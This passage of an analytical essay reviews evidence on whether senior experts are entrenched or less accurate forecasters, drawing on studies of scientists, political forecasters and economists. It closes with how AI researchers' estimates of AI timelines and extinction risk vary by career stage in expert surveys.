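The scientists' collaborators may have acted as gatekeepers more directly. In the subfields of the most eminent scientists, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few collaborators had served on funding panels, but did not rise where more had. The economists treat these comparisons as correlations, because subfields with well-connected collaborators may differ in other ways.

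The main results concern what other people published, and none of the results measures whether an eminent scientist was slow to revise a belief. A scientist who was completely open to criticism might still have intimidated outsiders. The economists also matched the dead scientists with living ones of about the same age, so their comparison provides little evidence on whether older scientists are more of an obstacle than younger ones.

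The findings suggest a problem for expert surveys. If outsiders avoid a field because of who leads it, a poll of that field will include too few people who approach its questions differently. Giving the leader less weight would not bring those people into the poll, and it might leave the leader's collaborators at full weight even though they probably share many of the leader's assumptions.

### How scientists' work changes with age

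The largest study of age and scientific work appeared in *Science* in May 2026. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes how Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans examined 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020. They measured academic age as years since first publication and studied two kinds of creativity.

A paper scores highly for novelty if it cites work from fields that earlier papers had not connected. It scores highly for disruption if later papers cite it without citing the older work it was built on. Suppose a paper draws on two earlier theories, and ten later papers cite it. If eight of them cite neither theory, the paper seems to have replaced the theories, but if eight cite the theories as well, it seems to have added to them.

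As scientists grow older, their papers become more novel but less disruptive. Wu told Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, that ageing scientists "are not less creative, they are just creative differently", because they have more knowledge to combine. So whether older scientists are less innovative depends on which kind of innovation one counts, which may be why earlier research gave mixed results.

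The researchers also found that the average age of the papers a scientist cites increases by about one month for each year of their career. They call this the "nostalgia effect". The paper a scientist cites most often over their career typically appeared two years before their own first publication. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier working paper by Cui, Wu and Evans, found that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a career and twelve years old after forty years.

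One month a year is a fairly small drift. If scientists cited the same papers throughout their careers, their references would age by a full year every year. The actual figure implies that scientists replace most of their old references with newer ones, although they gradually fall behind the research front.

Reviewers also partly determine which papers an author cites. Wu and his colleagues compared preprints with the published versions of the same papers and found that older reviewers push younger authors to cite older work. A young scientist may therefore cite older work because of who reviewed the paper.

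Evans goes further in his comments to Steimer, saying that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". The working paper's evidence for an active fight comes from how scientists cite each other. A computer model sorted about 236 million citations by purpose, and the researchers counted those used for contrast or comparison as critical. The share of papers containing at least one critical citation rose by about 15% over thirty years of a career, and the criticism fell disproportionately on younger authors. But this measure would also count citations that merely compare two results. Even real criticism may be correct, and a scientist with thirty years in a field should be able to spot more mistakes than a beginner.

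Novelty and disruption scores don't measure how willing a scientist is to change their mind. Someone could write a highly disruptive paper at 28 and then refuse to listen to objections to it for forty years. A scientist could also abandon a favourite theory at 65, which Planck thought rare, and explain why in a paper that would score low on both measures because it cites the usual literature and replaces none of it.

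Packalen and Bhattacharya address the question a little more directly in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, using the text of nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946 to identify new ideas and see who built on them. Younger researchers built on new ideas more often, but the teams most likely to try them had a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biomedicine usually runs the laboratory. Experienced scientists seem willing to support work on new ideas, at least when someone younger does much of it. However, trying an idea is different from believing it, and young researchers also have reason to try new ideas because they need a topic that nobody already dominates.

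### Watching scientists revise

A direct test of whether scientists revise their beliefs requires knowing what they believed before new evidence arrived, what they believed afterwards, and how far the evidence should have moved them. McDiarmid (2021) measured all three in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, asking psychologists about published findings that several laboratories were about to test again. The analysis included 1,096 people, from graduate students to faculty members.

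Each participant read short summaries of up to three original studies. They estimated how large each effect really was and how likely it was to be more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a difference between groups of more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Twelve to eighteen months later, they read the results of the new studies and answered again. McDiarmid reminded them of the original findings but not of their own earlier answers.

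McDiarmid calculated what each person should have concluded by combining their first opinion with the new result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise. If *m*₀ is the effect a person expected and *s*₀ expresses how uncertain they were, while *m*₁ and *s*₁ are the replication's result and its margin of error, the new best estimate is

(*m*₀/*s*₀² + *m*₁/*s*₁²) / (1/*s*₀² + 1/*s*₁²)

A psychologist might expect an effect of 0.25 and be 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. If a large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, it counts for more than eight times as much as the original opinion because it is much more precise. The best estimate falls to about 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls to 27%. A psychologist who was more confident at the start would have to change their estimate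 less.

| Direction the evidence pointed | Average belief before | Average belief after | Calculated benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Up | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their minds a great deal, which Planck would not have expected. They moved about three-fifths of the way to the benchmark when the evidence supported a lower probability, and about two-fifths of the way when it supported a higher one. By this measure, they under-updated in both directions, meaning that they changed their probabilities by less than the new evidence justified.

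The benchmark is demanding because it assumes that people trust the replication completely, apart from the uncertainty that comes from its limited sample. A psychologist who thought there was a 40% chance that the replication was uninformative would have ended up at roughly 28%, as the participants did. To check whether distrust explained the shortfall, McDiarmid looked at cases in which participants gave the replication the best possible ratings. When the evidence should have lowered their belief, their average belief afterwards was 17%, well above the benchmark of 4%. Distrust therefore seems to explain only some of the shortfall, unless people had doubts that the ratings didn't capture.

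The evidence that this was entrenchment is weak. Participants rated how much they wanted each finding to hold up, on a five-point scale. Those who wanted it more lost more confidence after an unfavourable replication, apparently because they had started with more. Among people who began equally confident, those who rated one point higher on the scale ended up about two percentage points more confident. The full range of the scale would account for only about nine points, compared with an average shortfall of 23.

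McDiarmid also found little sign that participants judged a replication's methods more harshly after seeing an unwelcome result. Those who considered themselves experts on bias revised their beliefs no better than anyone else. People with more intellectual humility, meaning that they accept they might be wrong, moved slightly further in the right direction. Some participants had predicted how they would respond to different results, and they later revised their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted.

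These conditions made it easier for participants to change their minds. They were answering a survey, and most had probably never defended the findings in public. The evidence was a clear number from a large study, and new arguments about AI risk rarely come with evidence like that. Someone who had built a career on one of the findings might have reacted differently. Participants' ratings of how much they wanted a finding to hold up are only a rough substitute for having a reputation at stake.

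Other research suggests that scientists can also revise their beliefs too much. *How do Researchers Update Their Beliefs?*, a 2023 conference abstract, reports that 214 scientists taking part in replication projects overreacted to results. They gave their opinions before collecting data, after seeing their own results and again after seeing those of the other laboratories. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the original idea fell sharply, and the size of the measured effect made little difference.

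The two groups may have differed because the 214 scientists had helped to produce the evidence and trusted it more. They may also have been following a crude rule, treating a significant result as a yes and any other as a no. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues, 2023), psychologists read about imaginary sets of four experiments, and their belief in a theory rose with the number of significant results. Such a rule could make people revise too little after a very precise study and too much after a weak one, even if they had no attachment to their earlier beliefs.

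McDiarmid recorded each participant's age and career position but had no hypotheses about either. He posted the data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, so anyone could check whether the professors fell further short of the benchmark than the graduate students did. Such a difference would be much better evidence for discounting senior experts than the age of the papers they cite.

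## Are senior and well-known experts more accurate forecasters?

Researchers have checked experts' estimates against the facts in politics, the life sciences and economics, and found little connection between seniority and accuracy in any of these fields. Famous political experts were slightly less accurate than their peers.

### Political experts

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the accountability experiments, spent two decades collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts and more than 82,000 predictions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Philip Tetlock*. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave (2007) puts the number of forecasts at 28,000. The first count is higher because the experts gave a probability for each possible answer to a question, and a typical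 question had three, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

Tetlock scored calibration separately from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The Brier score combines them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + *o*(1 − *o*)

Here *o* is the share of events that happened, across all the forecasts. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and *o*.

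Philip Tetlock said in the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Suppose someone gives 90% to each of ten events and seven happen. Her calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, her discrimination is zero because all her forecasts are the same, and *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share of events that happened, is 0.21. Her Brier score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% every time.

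Lowering all her forecasts to 70% would improve her score to 0.21, and someone who knew nothing about politics could make that adjustment. Poor discrimination can't be corrected this way, because the forecasts don't contain the missing information. If senior or famous experts are merely overconfident, the right response is to adjust their estimates. There is a case for giving them less weight only if they are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

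Tetlock found almost no relationship between experts' backgrounds and the accuracy of their forecasts. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a review of Tetlock's book, reports that education, years of experience, academic employment and access to classified information made no statistically significant difference. If the comparisons included all 284 experts, any correlation above about 0.12 would have been significant. A true correlation much above 0.2 is therefore unlikely, and even 0.2 would mean that experience explained only 4% of the variation in accuracy.

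Of these background factors, fame had the strongest relationship with accuracy, and it was mildly negative. LeCompte adds, in the chapter-by-chapter review *Expert Political Judgment*, that overconfidence rose with media prominence. Tetlock also found that experts who argued in terms of "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (correlation 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). He thought confidence and media attention influenced each other, since journalists may prefer to quote confident people and confident people may seek out journalists.

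People who were already overconfident may become famous more easily, so giving interviews does not necessarily make anyone a worse forecaster. For someone combining estimates, the cause matters less than whether the pattern holds among the experts in question, and Tetlock's correlations are too small to predict much about one person's accuracy.

Thinking style predicted accuracy better than background did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a summary by Jason Collins, foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Shrinking hedgehogs' probabilities can't correct their poorer discrimination.

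Foxes also revised more when events surprised them. Tetlock had experts state in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view of a country was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view and gives a coup a 20% chance if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is. If the coup happens, her confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

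Collins's notes in *21 Expert Political judgment* report that, when surprised, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs about 19%. In this example, a fox would end up at about 66% and a hedgehog at about 76%.

This is better evidence of entrenchment than McDiarmid's survey of psychologists, because each expert had said beforehand how much the outcome should count. But the difference was between styles of thinking, which gives no reason to expect the same difference between a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old.

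Experts whose forecasts failed had several ways to avoid fully revising their beliefs. They said their timing was wrong, the outcome they predicted had nearly happened, or bad luck had intervened. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Experts also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they actually had.

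Such an excuse may be true, since events with a 10% chance do happen and some coups nearly succeed. But a fair-minded expert would also apply this reasoning to successes and sometimes admit to having been nearly wrong. In the dispute about AI, people who expect a catastrophe and people who expect progress to stall can both use the excuse about timing and say that the event hasn't happened yet. Distant dates leave the most room for this excuse. That may be why strong proponents of AI risk, according to an abstract on Wharton's page for Tetlock, made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones.

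The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock chose relatively difficult and controversial questions and left out those that experts would have found too easy. If so, the study shows how experts perform on questions that divide their field, and they may deserve much more trust on other questions. This is a fair defence of experts in general, but it gives little reason to trust them more on AI risk, which is as controversial as anything Tetlock asked about.

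### Scientists tested on their own subject

Political forecasting may be unusual because so much depends on accidents. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether higher-status experts were more accurate on factual questions in medicine, ecology, epidemiology, and pest and disease control. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts, who had between 0 and 50 years of relevant experience.

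Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated everyone present from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. A person's status was the average rating they received from the others. Everyone then answered five to ten questions whose answers the organisers knew, for instance from experimental results not yet published. After seeing and discussing each other's answers, they privately answered again.

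The participants agreed closely about who would do well. Their self-ratings correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most knew each other only from a one-minute introduction. Ratings rose with years of experience and, less consistently, with publications and qualifications.

Burgman and colleagues scored accuracy by measuring how far each best guess was from the truth, using a logarithmic scale fitted to the range of the group's answers so that one wild guess couldn't dominate. They called the average of these distances the average log-ratio error. A negative correlation below means that people with higher status made smaller errors.

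| Workshop | People | Status and error, before discussion | Status and error, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of the twelve correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But workshops this small can detect only strong relationships. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The average correlation across the six workshops, weighted toward the larger ones, is about −0.19 before discussion and −0.18 after. Chance alone would produce an average that far from zero about 6% of the time.

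The experts whom others rated highly were therefore probably a little more accurate. Luck greatly affects a score on five or ten questions, which would hide some of a real relationship. Even so, a correlation of −0.19 means status explained less than 4% of the variation in error. Burgman and colleagues extend their conclusion to years of experience and publications, but they report correlations with accuracy only for the ratings.

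Senior people do sometimes listen to others, as the frog ecologists did. Those with higher status were slightly less accurate before the participants saw each other's answers and more accurate afterwards, and several of the most experienced improved a great deal. But this was one group of 13, and its members could revise privately, on questions that probably had little to do with their reputations.

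*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) also measured calibration, using questions for experts on the Great Barrier Reef. Among 76 participants, only six of whom were over 60, neither age nor the title of doctor or professor made a clear difference to accuracy or calibration. People with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated than people with none. That could be a benefit of research experience or a chance result of making many comparisons.

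In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a dull task, pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes, under 15 different payments or other incentives. They measured accuracy by the average gap between predicted and actual points. Accuracy did not correlate with an expert's academic rank, citations, field or experience with similar experiments.

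Experts beat non-experts at predicting how many points people would score, but not at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Their training seems to have helped them judge the general level of the results more than tell the better incentives from the worse ones. In Tetlock's terms, this advantage is closer to calibration than to discrimination.

Averaging the experts' predictions improved accuracy far more than picking senior experts did. The mean was more accurate than 96% of the individual predictions. Burgman and colleagues also found that a group's average after discussion was usually at least as accurate as its highest-status member, although that member did slightly better in the risk-analysis workshop.

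All these studies compare experts with other experts, who already know a great deal, and people might learn much more in their first decade in a field than in their fourth. Burgman and colleagues point to a lack of feedback as another reason why experience might add so little. Experience does improve the judgement of weather forecasters, whose predictions carry their names and are checked within days. Someone who has thought about the long-term dangers of AI for thirty years has had no comparable feedback on that question, whichever conclusion they reached.

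### How careers affect what people report

Senior and junior experts who believe the same things can also make different forecasts. Employers and audiences judge forecasters by their forecasts, which gives forecasters a reason to report something other than their honest estimates. Economists have developed two theories of this incentive, which make conflicting predictions about young forecasters.

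In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argue that people copy each other to protect their reputations. Suppose two analysts, Maya and Tom, each say whether a company will do well or badly. Each has an even chance of being able, and neither knows whether they are. Able analysts all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the others might as well toss a coin. An employer who assumes that both report what their own evidence suggests can work out the chance that Tom is able:

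| Tom's forecast | If Maya agreed | If Maya disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreement makes Tom look better because two able analysts never disagree. Being wrong in company costs him little, but being wrong alone is a disaster. Suppose Maya has spoken first and Tom's evidence points the other way. If *q* is the probability that his own evidence is right, contradicting her is better for his reputation only when

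0.53*q* + 0.13(1 − *q*) > 0.46*q* + 0.65(1 − *q*)

which requires *q* to be at least 88%. In this example he is only 50% sure after hearing Maya, so he repeats her forecast, and his agreement tells the employer nothing. Someone with an established reputation has less reason to do this, so the theory suggests that junior people will stay closest to the consensus.

Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole predict almost the reverse in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996). In their model, observers watch how a person's own estimate changes over time, and able people receive more precise evidence. Suppose the quantity in question has a standard deviation of 1 around what everybody expects. Each new piece of evidence has an error of 0.5 for an able forecaster and 1 for a weaker one. If *h* is one divided by the square of that error, the typical size of the revision after the *t*-th piece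 of evidence is the square root of

*h* / [(1 + (*t* − 1)*h*)(1 + *th*)]

| Piece of evidence | Typical revision, able forecaster | Typical revision, weaker forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.29 |

Able forecasters initially depart further from the consensus because they have good evidence, and they revise less later because their earlier forecasts were nearly right. Newcomers who want to look able therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how far they disagree with the consensus, while experts with long records have an incentive to barely revise their stated forecasts. As in Falk and Zimmermann's model, an established expert can look entrenched even after privately changing their mind.

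### Analysts and economists

Evidence from stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, supports the herding theory for young forecasters. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among equally accurate analysts, the inexperienced were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts that departed from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus and were less likely to forecast early.

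Experienced analysts are bolder, probably because their jobs are safer, much as the established geologists in Messeri's study could risk supporting continental drift before others did. Dismissals alone can't explain the pattern, since firms that get rid of bold beginners should be left with more cautious analysts.

Inexperienced analysts also revised their forecasts more often. This fits Prendergast and Stole's account, in which old-timers hardly change their views, but a simpler explanation is that analysts who follow the consensus have to revise whenever it changes, while those who forecast early and well have less to correct. The number of revisions also doesn't show whether they were large enough.

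Macroeconomic forecasters also make bolder predictions, further from the consensus, as they age. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) studied predictions that *Business Week* published between 1971 and 1992. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that the sample contained 118 economists and 15 models. For each additional ten years of experience, forecasts of economic growth were a further 0.22 percentage points from the consensus. Growth itself is often only 2 or 3%. Bold forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy declined as forecasters became older and more established.

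This may not be evidence against the claim that established forecasters under-react to news. A forecaster who kept last year's view while everyone else responded to the news would also end up far from the consensus. Researchers would need to follow each person's forecasts of the same quantity as news arrived to tell boldness from stubbornness.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey and also contradicted his result. It attributed the conflict to a difference in the surveys' methods. *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, whereas the Philadelphia survey keeps them anonymous. If anonymity explains the conflict, older economists were no worse at forecasting, but they made worse forecasts when the public could see their names.

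However, *Financial Analyst Boldness and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than those that followed the herd, and that analysts with more experience and better records were more likely to make them. This may be because an analyst who departs from the consensus about one company has often learned something that others don't know. Macroeconomists mostly share the same public statistics, so an unusual forecast from one of them is less likely to reflect private knowledge. An AI researcher with an unusual estimate could be in either position, depending on whether the estimate rests on knowledge of unreleased models or on arguments that anyone can read.

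Employers may reward something other than accuracy at every career stage. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. When analysts covered shares that their own firm had helped to sell, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. AI companies and organisations that campaign about AI risk may also prefer certain answers. Discounting experts' opinions by age would not correct for this pressure, which depends on who pays them.

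Forecasters can also revise their estimates too much. In *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found that individual forecasters typically did, while the average of their forecasts moved too little. When a forecaster raised an estimate, the outcome tended to fall short of it. Both patterns can occur because each forecaster sees only part of the news, and the average responds weakly to evidence that only a few people have noticed. A survey average that hardly moves therefore doesn't prove that the people surveyed are entrenched.

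### What it costs to admit a mistake

These theories assume that observers punish people for changing their minds, or at least that forecasters expect them to. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, examined both assumptions with 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists. Each read a story in which another laboratory repeated a study on a large scale and failed to find the original effect. Half imagined that the original finding was their own, and half imagined it was somebody else's. In some versions, the original scientist posted online that "it looks like I was wrong". In others, the scientist still believed the effect was real.

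Participants then answered 15 questions on a five-point scale, including whether the scientist had used questionable methods and whether people would still want to work with them. Higher scores mean more damage to the scientist's reputation.

| | Scientist admits being wrong | Scientist does not |
|---|---|---|
| Damage people expected to themselves | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Damage people assigned to someone else | 2.09 | 2.38 |

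Scientists expected about one standard deviation more damage to their own reputations than they assigned to another person in the same situation. They assigned about half a standard deviation less damage to another scientist who admitted the mistake, but those imagining their own case expected an admission to make almost no difference overall.

The lower row probably understates the harm to a scientist's reputation. Participants judging someone else said how they personally would react, while those judging themselves said how other scientists would react, and most people probably think they are fairer than their colleagues. Fetterman and Sassenberg also recruited partly through Twitter, where they suspected that supporters of replication were more common. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) disputes their interpretation, citing a survey of the American public as evidence that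 the fear of a failed replication may be justified.

The reaction may also depend on the audience. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers thought less of people who gave way in a brief argument, while the person who had persuaded them thought more of them. An AI expert who changes sides in public faces both kinds of audience, as well as former allies, a group that neither study included.

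Entrenchment depends mostly on how much harm people expect from admitting a mistake. A scientist who wrongly believes that an admission will be ruinous has the same reason to keep quiet as one who is right about it. It is unknown whether this fear grows or fades over a career. Fetterman and Sassenberg did not report separate results for the 94 of their 281 participants who had tenure, and they left open whether a mistake does more harm to a junior scientist or a professor.

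## Do AI researchers' views on risk differ by career stage?

Junior and senior AI researchers give similar answers in surveys. Most of the comparisons concern timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) rather than risk. The best evidence on risk is an October 2023 survey, in which people who had spent longer in their field were somewhat less worried. Answers differed more by where researchers studied, how much they had thought about the question, and whether they work on AI safety.

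The comparisons by career stage are also old. The latest uses answers collected less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have changed since. The same team repeated its survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists those results as "coming soon".

### When researchers expect human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, invites people who recently published at leading AI conferences to take its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). One of the survey's main questions is when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

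The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a regression that predicts the number of years each respondent expected until HLMI. It measures seniority as years since starting a PhD. The regression used the logarithm of the forecast, so a coefficient of *b* multiplies the forecast by *e* to the power *b*. The table shows these multipliers.

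| Difference between two researchers | Coefficient | Forecast multiplied by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more senior | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.42 |
| One standard deviation more cited | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.17 |
| First degree in Europe, not Asia | 0.52 | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.56 |
| First degree in North America, not Asia | 1.05 | 2.86 | 1.90 to 4.30 |

Neither seniority nor citations had a statistically significant effect on when researchers expected HLMI. The sample was large enough to show that researchers educated in North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those educated in Asia, but too small to rule out a moderate effect of seniority. If a junior researcher said 40 years, a colleague one standard deviation more senior might typically have said anything from 34 to 57.

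*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of a similar population. The researchers contacted all 2,652 authors from two leading conferences, and about 20% replied. They also re-interviewed some of the 2016 respondents. The main sample forecast a slightly easier milestone, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them.

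Zhang and colleagues tested whether the timelines given by 289 of these people depended on years since a first degree, citations, gender, region, workplace, conference or familiarity with AI safety. Years since a first degree and citations again had no significant effect. More senior researchers tended to give slightly later dates in 2016 and slightly earlier ones in 2019, as one would expect from chance. People educated in Asia again gave earlier dates than those educated in North America, but Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made.

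A reader of the 2022 ESPAI, which had 738 respondents, plotted their timelines against their years of experience and found little or no correlation, though the trend line showed slightly later dates for more experienced respondents. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) divided respondents into four groups by time in their field (208 people) and four by citations (229 people). Neither time in the field nor citations made a significant difference to timelines.

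These results also count against an old joke that AI forecasters predict the breakthrough will arrive just in time for them to see it. If this were true, older researchers would give earlier dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 by comparing the dates in 95 published predictions with when each predictor could expect to die. Only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is about how many would by chance if the gaps between the two dates were spread evenly over 80 years.

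A researcher's timeline for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a poor guide to how dangerous they think it will be. Someone who expects HLMI by 2030 may also expect it to go well. In one of their regressions, Zhang and colleagues included how good or bad respondents expected HLMI to be overall, and found no significant relationship with timelines. So even a firm finding that senior researchers expect HLMI later would not show that they are less worried about it.

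### How dangerous researchers think it will be

The 2023 ESPAI asked its 2,778 participants to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity. For the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Grace and colleagues report how many people in each career group gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from AI, such as human extinction. Among all participants, 57.8% did. The survey took place in late 2023, so people who had started a PhD by 2018, 2013 or 2003 had started at least about 5, 10 or 20 years earlier. This allows a comparison of two measures of seniority.

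| At least this many years | Since starting a PhD | In current field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 54.7% | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. That fairly describes the PhD column, but the figure for participants with at least 20 years in their current field is almost ten points lower than the figure for all participants. Fewer than half of this group gave 5% or more, so their median must have been below the 5% usually quoted for AI researchers as a whole.

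The groups overlap, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. Someone with 25 years in the field is counted in all three groups in that column and in the total. If exactly half of the participants had at least five years in their field, and 54.4% of that half gave at least 5%, then 61.2% of the newer half must have done so to produce the overall result.

How seniority is measured matters almost as much as seniority itself. At 10 and 20 years, the two columns differ by about seven points, perhaps because some senior scientists moved into AI long after their PhD. On a third measure, citations, the most cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. The share was 62.3% among people with at least 100 citations, 59.0% among those with at least 1,000 and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000.

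Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The article gives no group sizes, but they appear to have been small. Grace and colleagues looked up the public records of 369 respondents, including their citations. About 62% of participants gave usable answers to the HLMI timeline question. That share of 369 is 228, almost exactly the number of people in the timeline comparison by citations, so the citation figures for risk probably come from fewer than 400 people. The risk comparison by time in field may have been about as small, because the corresponding timeline comparison covered only 208 people.

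The typical participant had worked in their area of AI for five years, so perhaps only a few dozen had 20 years or more. If that group had 40 people, the margin of error on the 48% would be about 15 points either way, and the difference from the overall figure could easily be due to chance. If it had 300, the margin would be less than six points, and the difference would probably be real.

A real difference between senior and junior researchers might not change the average much. Suppose a tenth of the senior group answered 2% where junior researchers answered 5%. The share of senior researchers giving at least 5% would be ten percentage points lower, but their mean would be only 0.3 points lower. If that tenth had answered 2% where juniors answered 30%, the share would be lower by the same ten points, but the mean would be 2.8 points lower. The published shares are compatible with either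 case.

Such a difference also wouldn't explain why experienced researchers worry less. They may have watched earlier predictions about AI fail or learned something about the technology that newcomers haven't, or they may be defending a view they formed long ago. People who entered the field in 2003 also joined a different profession from those who entered in 2020, when large language models were already attracting attention, so the two generations might have disagreed at any age.

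Similar averages also don't rule out entrenchment. If half of the senior researchers were stuck on a high estimate and half on a low one, their average could still match that of the juniors. Hinton and Jordan are both very senior, and they disagree about almost everything to do with AI risk.

### Which senior researchers are missing

Senior researchers are less likely to answer these surveys. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for a sample of people who didn't respond. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had a lower h-index (the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each). In 2023, people with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited.

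One AI researcher who ignored an invitation to the 2023 survey told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that such surveys attract people who don't get much email or are keen to be heard, "so more junior people". Other surveys of the field also include many early-career researchers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own, 42% of the AI researchers were PhD students and 12% were full professors.

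The shortage of senior people affects the headline result only if their opinions differ from those of juniors. Participants with at least 1,000 citations were about as likely as everyone else to give 5% or more, so counting them at their true share would hardly change that figure. This assumes that the senior people who answered resemble those who didn't. Professors who dismiss the subject may be especially likely to ignore the survey, and giving more weight to the professors who replied would not correct for those missing opinions.

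AI Impacts tries to keep people's opinions about AI from affecting whether they take its survey by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit in protest over the extinction questions. The survey's FAQ also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents did not take part because of their opinions, though AI Impacts doubts the figure is that high.

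The 2023 survey invited only researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2022. That excluded eminent researchers who had stopped publishing there and young engineers at AI companies who had never published. Jordan and Coxon could each have views typical of a group that the survey hardly reached.

### Where the differences are larger

Participants in the 2023 survey also answered one of three questions that asked directly about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% among both academics and people in industry. It was 10% among people with a first degree from Asia and 5% among those educated in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought about the issue "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little.

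Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about the issue because they are already concerned, so the 9% isn't necessarily the better-informed answer. The question's wording made a similar difference. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing the catastrophe and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control advanced AI systems. The second event is a special case of the first, so its probability shouldn't be higher. Different people answered each version, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups probably didn't hold such different views.

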